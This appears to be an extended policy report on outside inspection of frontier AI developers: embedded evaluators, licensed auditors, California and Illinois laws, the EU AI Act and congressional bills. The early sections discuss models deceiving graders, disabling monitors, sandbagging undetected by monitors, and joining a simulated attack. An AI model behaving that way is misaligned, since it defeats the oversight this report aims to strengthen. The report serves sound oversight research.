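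The inspector would then read the tasks, scoring rules and recorded attempts from that period. If Wren had planned to deceive its graders and repeatedly received high scores for doing so, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The inspector should also ask how Calder had responded to warning signs. If engineers repeatedly responded to alarming reasoning by training Wren on more pleasant examples, Wren might have learned only to write more pleasantly. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this corrective training is acceptable. Calder could support the claim with a random sample of tasks that inspectors had tried and failed to exploit, and a record of its interventions. This would not prove the claim, because the fault might lie in a task outside the sample.

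One well-documented case of Wren disabling a monitor during a realistic test would cast serious doubt on the second claim. Clean results are harder to interpret, because their value depends on whether the tests would have caught a model that had the tendency. One way to check is to run the tests on a model with a known fault. Charnock and colleagues describe such a case at Anthropic, where automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

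OpenAI's version of this claim, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that strong evaluations and red-teaming "do not elicit subversion". This describes what happened in the tests, whereas Apollo's earlier version describes what the model is inclined to do. OpenAI's version could therefore be true of a model that behaved well only while its examiners watched.

The claim about internal use contains the word "never", so a single genuine attempt in the logs would refute it. To confirm it, an inspector would need to know what the logs leave out. METR and Redwood estimated that the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation lacked about 10% of the agents' activity. If Calder's logs had a gap of that size, the inspector could report only that the recorded part contained no attempt.

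The inspector could test the fourth claim by mixing examples of subversive reasoning into ordinary records and counting how many of them Calder's monitors flagged. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to the model's reasoning and 80% with it, which still leaves a fifth undetected. Evidence that Wren could plan without writing anything down would weaken the claim further. OpenAI found that its Astra model was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. When told to underperform on tests, Astra could also do so in ways that escaped monitors built to catch this. The other three claims depend partly on this one, because finding no suspicious reasoning is reassuring only if such reasoning would be visible.

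Apollo may not get enough access to answer any of these questions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Inspectors could still find a counterexample in a sample that small, but they could not confirm from the sample that the rest of the training was sound, let alone that no model had attempted subversion at work. Apollo plans two public reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

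### What the chief executives pledged and what the companies signed

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

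Anthropic's arrangement with METR is close to what Amodei described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, though Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The contract also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside the company. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).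 Under that rule, an engineer worried about a manager's decision might well keep quiet.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

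Both descriptions can be accurate, since an assessor may see very sensitive material within a narrow area. But assessors can't walk over to a colleague or search old messages when they have a question, as an employee usually can. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, and considers the assessors credible. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's more demanding promise. The agreements may still lead to something better, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

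### Cost and disruption

Hosting inspectors takes up the time of engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers, who have to vet the inspectors, issue their laptops, answer their questions and perhaps escort them around the building. Charnock and colleagues reply that much of this resembles taking on new employees. Standard contracts and a single liaison officer would reduce the work, and Calder could label the inspectors' test traffic so that its security team did not chase false alarms. Incidents also take up money and time. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though nobody can show that inspectors would have prevented it.

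Inspection need not delay a release, because inspectors can assess training while it runs. Some supporters of inspection add that inspectors could save a developer money by spotting faulty training tasks early. Apollo Research is sceptical of this argument, even though it would help Apollo's cause. Developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful, and they know their systems better than outsiders do. Outsiders are most needed to find faults that do not hurt the product, so the developer has less to gain from paying for the search.

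Legal exposure is harder to address. A court may order a company to hand over what its inspectors wrote. The American bank Capital One, for example, had to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessment remains voluntary, developers that invite inspectors take on a risk that rivals can avoid by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that inspectors notify the developer of any legal demand for their documents and seek confidential treatment for sensitive material, but they accept that much of the risk is unavoidable because inspectors are there to find problems.

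The shortage of evaluators may be the tightest limit on placing inspectors inside developers. Sending six people to one company is a large commitment for an organisation as small as METR. Inspectors also need the skill to use their access. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to produce more evaluators over time. Until it does, each inspector who moves into a developer's office is likely to give up other work, such as testing models before release.

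## Licensing private inspectors and building a market for them

There are too few embedded inspectors, and developers can narrow the scope of the inspectors' contracts. Supporters of licensing hope to solve both problems with a market in which the government decides who is fit to inspect AI companies, and private firms and nonprofits compete for the work. Steady fees would attract people and investment, and the licence would keep inspectors answerable to the public.

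### From verifiable claims to regulatory markets

In April 2020 a large group of researchers complained in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) that AI companies were publishing ethical principles that outsiders could not check. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people could test against evidence. They compared AI with flying, where passengers trust an airliner because of the technology, laws and institutions behind it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. On auditing, they recommended only that a task force research how to conduct and fund audits.

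Two of the co-authors, Gillian Hadfield (now at Johns Hopkins University) and Jack Clark (then at OpenAI, now at Anthropic), had already proposed a more ambitious plan in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint released in December 2019. They developed it further in a longer article, which a law journal published in 2026.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a broad goal into detailed requirements for a fast-changing technology. Companies and standards bodies have more of the skill but no democratic mandate. The lack of a mandate mattered little in 1836, when a private institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring algorithm, so engineers should not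 settle that question among themselves. The public also cannot easily follow how the standards are written or what they require. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

Under this proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and can switch. The private regulators may write rules and check compliance in the usual way, or invent new tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. The government audits them and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licences.

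In Hadfield and Clark's example, the government wants to stop people using frontier models to make biological weapons. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts awards the licences. At first, the group applies only a general principle, that a company's testing should justify high confidence that attackers cannot use the model to make certain toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the licensed companies often, and add more exact measures as they learn. Hadfield and Clark expect that groups such as METR would either attract much larger donations or become businesses.

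Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could invent the necessary tests themselves, but their own account of China is some evidence that they could. China's standards authorities turned general rules on generative AI into specific tests, in which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. So a government can write detailed tests quickly. But a model could pass them and still be dangerous, and Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the tests affect the quality or cost of AI systems.

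### Accrediting the auditors and auditing their work

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms and nonprofits do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and that a state monopoly on auditing would put too much power over AI in one place. They also reject a purely private system, because someone has to set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. The proposed supervision is especially important because several of the co-authors work for organisations that could gain customers from this plan, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company.

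Licensing would start with accreditation. A basic qualification would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as alignment or biosecurity. An organisation could earn accreditation through its qualified staff and quality controls. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work on an audit. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to recruit academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the skills and might welcome the income.

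A separate body would oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the PCAOB after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could pay higher salaries than the civil service, and the government would have final approval over its standards. It would inspect auditors' work, fine those who broke the rules, refer serious cases for enforcement, and revoke accreditation. To check an audit, it might give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reached the same result.

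Such a body could fall under the influence of the industry it oversees. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give many board seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint and remove members. They accept that the necessary laws may take years. In the meantime, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reports on how many auditors there are and how good their work is.

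Auditors also need some legal protection. A small firm that criticises a very large developer might face a ruinous lawsuit if the developer's share price fell, so it might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues would shield auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as at least one of the two parties, developer or auditor, remains liable for harm.

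### The chain of trust

Suppose a firm called Pell wants to audit Calder. The government first approves the oversight body's standards. The oversight body, or an accreditation programme it supervises, then checks Pell's staff, methods and finances and accredits the firm. Pell signs a contract with Calder, examines the company and writes a report. The report gives the scope of the audit, what Pell could not examine, and how much confidence the evidence supports, using one of the four AI Assurance Levels. Calder's board receives the full version. The public receives a summary, with a statement from Pell that it is fair. A hospital group, an insurer and a ministry can all rely on that summary, though none of them could have inspected Wren properly on its own.

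Recognition can end in several ways. If Calder loosens Wren's safeguards, Pell's conclusion may no longer hold, and Pell should downgrade it or mark it as under review. If Pell's work is careless, the oversight body can withdraw its accreditation, which would give the hospital reason to doubt Pell's other reports. If the oversight body is lax, the governments behind it can reject its standards or replace its board members. The hospital relies on all of these parties, although it has dealt with none of them except perhaps Calder.

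In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government licenses Pell directly, and Pell may impose requirements on Calder and collect fines. Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, Pell can only report what it finds and recommend repairs, and someone else has to make Calder act.

### Insurance and government contracts

A market also needs customers, which Hadfield and Clark would create by law. Brundage and colleagues would rely more, at least at first, on insurers and government buyers.

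Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because the risks are new, hard to measure and possibly catastrophic. These exclusions often need government approval, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly so that businesses know whether they are covered. If a hospital's policy stopped covering mistakes by Wren, the hospital would look for a separate policy. An insurer might offer better terms for a model that had passed an audit, which would give the hospital a financial reason to press Calder to have Wren audited. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed an underwriting standard that takes audits into account.

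This could work well for faults that occur often enough for insurers to estimate their cost, but it is less promising for rare disasters. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the operational risks of deploying AI and least useful for the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models. The hospital's insurer has little reason to care what Wren does on Calder's internal network before release, though that is where embedded inspectors most want to look.

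Governments could also refuse to buy an AI system unless an accredited auditor had examined it to a stated level of assurance, starting with sensitive fields such as health and defence. This would put pressure on developers with large public contracts, but little on those that sell nothing to governments. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing anything at all. Insurers and government buyers have little influence over such a company. A law could require it to be audited, but Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards for an auditor to apply.

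### California's two laws

California has gone furthest in setting up a public framework for private auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors.

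SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria and application process for IVOs (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds that include false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but need not include what it found at any company.

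Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". Another California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of whether Calder follows its framework would probably count. A test of whether Wren can write attack code would probably not count unless a state law, or a framework that Calder had to follow, required it. Much of the external testing by METR and Apollo Research may therefore fall outside the definition.

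The register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must describe their services, list any accreditations and explain which standards they apply, but they do not have to pass an examination. Their reports must describe any faults, possible remedies and important gaps in the access they received, and they must keep the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

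Registered auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had a major role at the client in the subject being audited within the past year. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on reports and independence instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

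Neither law creates a general duty to undergo an audit. SB 813 states that a company does not have to hire an IVO or have a covered audit in order to develop or operate an AI system in California. Designating an IVO does not mean the state endorses the systems it examines. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, the court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case.

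The original bill was much closer to a regulatory market. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The legislature dropped all these provisions.

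AB 1405 now provides a way to recognise auditors but sets no state standard for the audits themselves. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist. Citizen Portal reported that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" for this reason at a hearing, and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. She is right that clear standards are missing, though the chamber's members may have other reasons to dislike regulation.

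The laws' supporters can answer that institutions take time to build and that inspectors may soon have customers. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual third-party audits of major frontier developers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should set standards for an adequate audit.

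### The problem of fragmentation

Fragmentation is another worry for software companies that sell across the United States. If Illinois requires one kind of audit, California recognises a different set of auditors and other states add their own rules, Calder might have to pay several firms to examine the same controls. This would raise costs, especially for smaller developers, and waste scarce inspectors' time. Under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and accept audits done for similar purposes, but California cannot make other states do the same.

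Hadfield and Clark think a market could reduce the problem, because one inspector could hold licences from many governments. They imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represents the population, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one uses panels of citizens, like juries. One country trusts all seven, a second rejects the panels, and a third rejects the checks on training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, though each country may still set its own targets.

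This saves money only if governments' lists of licensed inspectors overlap. It may also put pressure on a government stricter than its neighbours, since companies will lobby it to accept the inspector they already use. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this but point out that the government could still refuse. Within the United States, a national rule would be simpler, and Newsom has called on the federal government to write one.

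### How many inspectors the market would need

The supply of inspectors is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues refer to the safety policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six people. As a rough estimate, one team of that size for each kind of risk at each of the seven developers would require 168 inspectors.

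| Scenario | Calculation | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams covering only the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend | 7 × 3 × 3 | 63 |
| Teams of six covering four kinds of risk | 7 × 4 × 6 | 168 |
| The same, with five more developers | 12 × 4 × 6 | 288 |

The middle scenario would require 168 specialist evaluators. If the few hundred at work at the end of 2025 numbered about 300, that would be more than half of them. More than 100 of the 300 worked for Britain's AI Security Institute, and private firms could not simply hire out government staff. The remaining specialists could barely fill the 168 places, and only if they gave up almost all their other work, including research and pre-release tests.

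The true requirement could be higher. Apollo's six people are examining only part of one model's training, so a team of six may be too small for a whole category of risk. A market also needs spare inspectors, because Calder cannot leave Pell unless another firm has people free. But the staff figures are almost a year old, ordinary security firms could do much of the information security work, and one team might cover two areas. AI agents could also read many of the records, though people would have to check their work.

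The cost looks more manageable. The British institute's budget of £66 million a year comes to at most £660,000 for each member of its technical staff, including computing, research and administration. At that rate, 168 inspectors would cost about £111 million a year, or £16 million per developer. This is a lot for a nonprofit but not for an industry that, as Hadfield and Clark observe, invests billions in making AI more capable. Money can expand the supply of inspectors, but training them takes time. A law requiring full audits of every developer at once would probably lead to many hurried audits. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that demand beyond what auditors can supply encourages them to cut corners. It would be more realistic to begin with the most advanced developers and widen the requirement as the number of qualified auditors grows.

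### Whether competition would lower standards

If Calder can choose its inspector, it may choose the most lenient. Other inspectors would then have to relax their standards or lose customers. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies pick their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

Hadfield and Clark reply that inspectors in their market would compete on cost and efficiency, not on quality, because any inspector that failed to achieve the government's outcome would lose its licence. This is persuasive for self-driving cars, since a government can count the crashes among each inspector's clients. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, because years could pass without an attack even if Pell's tests were poor. The expert group would have to judge Pell's methods rather than its results, and Pell might persuade the group that weak methods were good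 enough.

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that don't require waiting for a disaster. Standard contracts would make it harder for Calder to shop around for easy terms. The oversight body could repeat some audits and measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Lead auditors might also have to sign their findings, a rule that has improved the quality of financial audits. However, the oversight body would need skilled people for these checks and would have to recruit them from the same small pool that auditors come from.

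A shortage of inspectors would also make the threat of losing a licence less credible. If only three firms could inspect frontier developers, revoking one firm's licence might leave several companies without an inspector, so the government might prefer to warn the firm again. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to ensure that several inspectors can survive in each field, perhaps by capping each one's market share. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models competition between private regulators, raises the question of whether AI companies would buy up the new inspection firms. A licence could forbid this. The model also assumes a government strong enough to make every company that deploys advanced AI work with a regulator, which California has so far chosen not to require.

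Calder also has more to gain from finding a lenient inspector when a certificate is worth more. The original SB 813 would have made a certificate very valuable, because its presumption of reasonable care would have protected the developer in court. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad legal shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Under the bill's final version, Calder can show a court that it was audited, and the person suing can argue that the audit was poor.

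## Making inspection a public duty

A licensed auditor can examine Calder only if Calder signs a contract, and an embedded inspector can enter only if Calder invites one. The fourth position is that the state should inspect frontier developers itself or compel them to admit another inspector. This position has support across political lines. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that auditing of AI models "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

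### What the state can do that others cannot

A government can give its inspectors a right of entry, as America does at nuclear plants. A developer such as Calder could not then shorten a visit or leave an awkward training run out of the contract. The same power would cover companies that refuse voluntary inspection, and those such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. that have few customers to put pressure on them. This matters because, under a voluntary scheme, the public learns most about the developers that were already willing to be inspected.

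A public inspector's salary does not depend on whether Calder liked the inspector's last report. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) cites the scandals at Enron, the payments company Wirecard and Boeing as proof that profit can distort a company's checks on itself. But Enron and Wirecard also paid outside auditors, who approved false accounts for years. Those two cases therefore count at least as much against auditors who depend on their clients' fees as against internal checks.

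Some tests also require classified knowledge. To judge whether Wren could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know which details are missing from the public literature, and governments classify many of them. A state inspectorate can use specialists who already have security clearance. A private firm needs the government's permission to use such specialists for this work, so it cannot be wholly independent of the state in these tests.

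### When a public body should do the work itself

Private auditors can carry out compulsory inspections. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection regimes, almost all American, to find out when governments do the work and when they supervise private auditors. The regimes include those for civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The paper splits each audit into three jobs: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government checks only the auditors.

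The main explanation they offer is what they call criticality, which has four parts:

- how uncertain the risks are;
- how much harm people outside the company could suffer;
- how costly it is to verify that the company follows the rules;
- how sensitive the information is that an auditor must see.

Governments tend to take on more of the work as these rise. They also do more in industries with only a few large companies, where there are fewer audits to carry out.

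Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule from this pattern. A policymaker first asks how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. The company should choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test is standardised. The policymaker then asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. No government could test every model of radio, for example. Finally, the policymaker chooses an auditor based on both answers.

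Under the rule, public bodies would take a direct part in tests of advanced AI models that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and that need grey-box or white-box access. They might work in a team with publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms under public supervision could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which resemble established work in other industries. Stein and colleagues estimate that, even with this help, a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

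The evidence for the rule is limited because Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine regimes worked. They found that governments tend to do critical inspections themselves, and they assumed from earlier theory that a regime works best when the auditor suits the task. Their measures were also approximate. For example, they judged uncertainty about risk partly by the length of the relevant ISO standards and how many were still in draft.

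Stein and colleagues leave governance and security audits to private auditors, which also looks doubtful for a developer's internal use of its models. There is no standard test of whether Calder monitors its agents well enough, the evidence is highly sensitive, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that another company can suffer the harm. By their own criteria, the state should be more involved in this work. Someone who considers such harm unlikely could apply the same criteria and leave more to private auditors, and the paper treats the size of the risk as unsettled.

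### What European law demands

The European Union already has a power of compulsory inspection. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to determine whether it complies with the act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models, perhaps after an alert from the act's panel of scientists. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

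But the act does not require the office to examine every new model, and Article 92 gives it no right to enter a developer's premises. The rules also apply mainly to models on the European market. If Calder used a new version of Wren only for its own research, the office might have no power over it.

More regular testing comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as one way to show that they comply with the act. Soder and Oueslati urged the officials and experts drafting it to make outside assessment the default, exempting a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They argued that this would help European business. A small company building on a large developer's model usually has to accept the developer's terms and cannot afford to test the model itself. An independent assessment would give all such companies better information,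 at little cost to a developer that spends millions or billions on training.

The final code, from July 2025, came close to this proposal. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The model is "similarly safe" to another that has already gone through the full assessment.
- The developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

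Both exceptions could apply widely. The first relies on Calder's own comparison of its models, and the shortage of evaluators could make the second common. The AI Office can challenge Calder's reasoning, but it needs enough skilled staff to notice that something is wrong.

The act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or identify people by their faces. An outside examiner, which the act calls a notified body, must assess some of them before sale. Many medical devices containing AI need this assessment because medical law already requires it. Facial recognition systems need it too, unless the maker has fully applied recognised European standards. Most other systems on the act's list, including hiring tools, need only the maker's own assessment. A notified body that assesses a system under the act's own procedure can examine the training data. It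 therefore has a more definite right to see such data when inspecting a facial recognition system than most inspectors of frontier models have.

An amendment to the act called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gives companies more time to prepare for these rules. It postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028.

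### Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the strongest audit duty in America so far. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later.

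The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally. Calder therefore cannot omit its internal use of Wren from the framework, though it might omit that use from a voluntary test. The developer must also publish a report before deploying a new or substantially changed model.

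According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), however, the auditors only confirm that a company complies with its own framework, so the company largely sets the standard, as it does under the White House accord. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit duty. New York's legislature had approved a similar audit rule, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

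California's SB 813 does not require audits, but Governor Newsom's expert group, whose advice was due in November, could lead to stronger requirements. Johnson reported that the group would also recommend whether to require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators. The recommendation alone would not bind developers, but a law based on it could open training and internal use to direct inspection. Most existing rules cover those stages only through documents.

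### Government institutes without a right of entry

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, try to defeat their safeguards, and study whether people can keep control of them. They have also published Inspect, free software that other evaluators use to build and run tests. Developers cooperate voluntarily, as no British law requires them to admit the institute's staff, provide a model before release or act on the institute's findings.

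The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a similar position. It tests models and helps develop standards within the Commerce Department, and has agreements with several developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, and a House bill would establish it in law. Without that, a later secretary could close it or change its purpose.

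Developers are also formally free to decline the federal review of up to 30 days before release that President Trump's June order created, but refusing may be difficult in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new bill requiring official approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### The bills in Congress

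Congress has come close to debating a compulsory review but has not passed one. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected.

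Under the bill, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Brian Schatz, asking whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily restrain themselves. Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state rules.

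Warner's earlier proposal, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would instead make developers give a model's weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for non-compliance, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding noted that the bill did not make release depend on the agency finishing its tests and included no way to settle disputes over the results. Developers would have to hand over their most valuable secret, but the bill would not let the agency block a model's release even if it found a serious danger.

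Other senators considered a looser rule that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Companies could choose their own methods, but the secretary would still need people able to judge the proof. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled.

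Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing, and the November election improved the prospects for compulsory testing. Democrats won both chambers and are preparing bills that would require independent tests of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring a licence for each advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

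The House bill that would give CAISI a legal basis would also have it license private verification organisations to audit frontier developers for critical safety incidents. This resembles the market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and it would make the audits compulsory, which California did not.

| Regime | Legal force in early December 2026 | Lifecycle stages it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office evaluations | Compulsory when the office uses its power | Deployment and updates; earlier stages mostly through documents |
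| EU code of practice | Binding only on signatories, with two exceptions for outside tests | Release, deployment and major updates |
| EU notified bodies | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Design and data, release, substantial changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits compulsory from January 2028 | Internal use, release, deployment and updates, as far as the company's framework covers them |
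| Britain's AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Mostly release, with some tests after it |
| CAISI and the federal review | Voluntary | Mostly the last month before release |
| Warner's blocked bill | None | The 45 days before release; incidents |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | None | Mainly release |
| California's proposal for embedded evaluators | None | Potentially training, internal use and later stages |

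Existing laws barely cover training. Officials may be able to read about a training run afterwards, but no American or European rule in the table provides for routine inspection while a run is under way. Warner's 45 days would give testers more time than they usually get now, but testing would still start too late to prevent damage by an agent that escaped from its sandbox three months before release.

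### Hiring, political pressure and national borders

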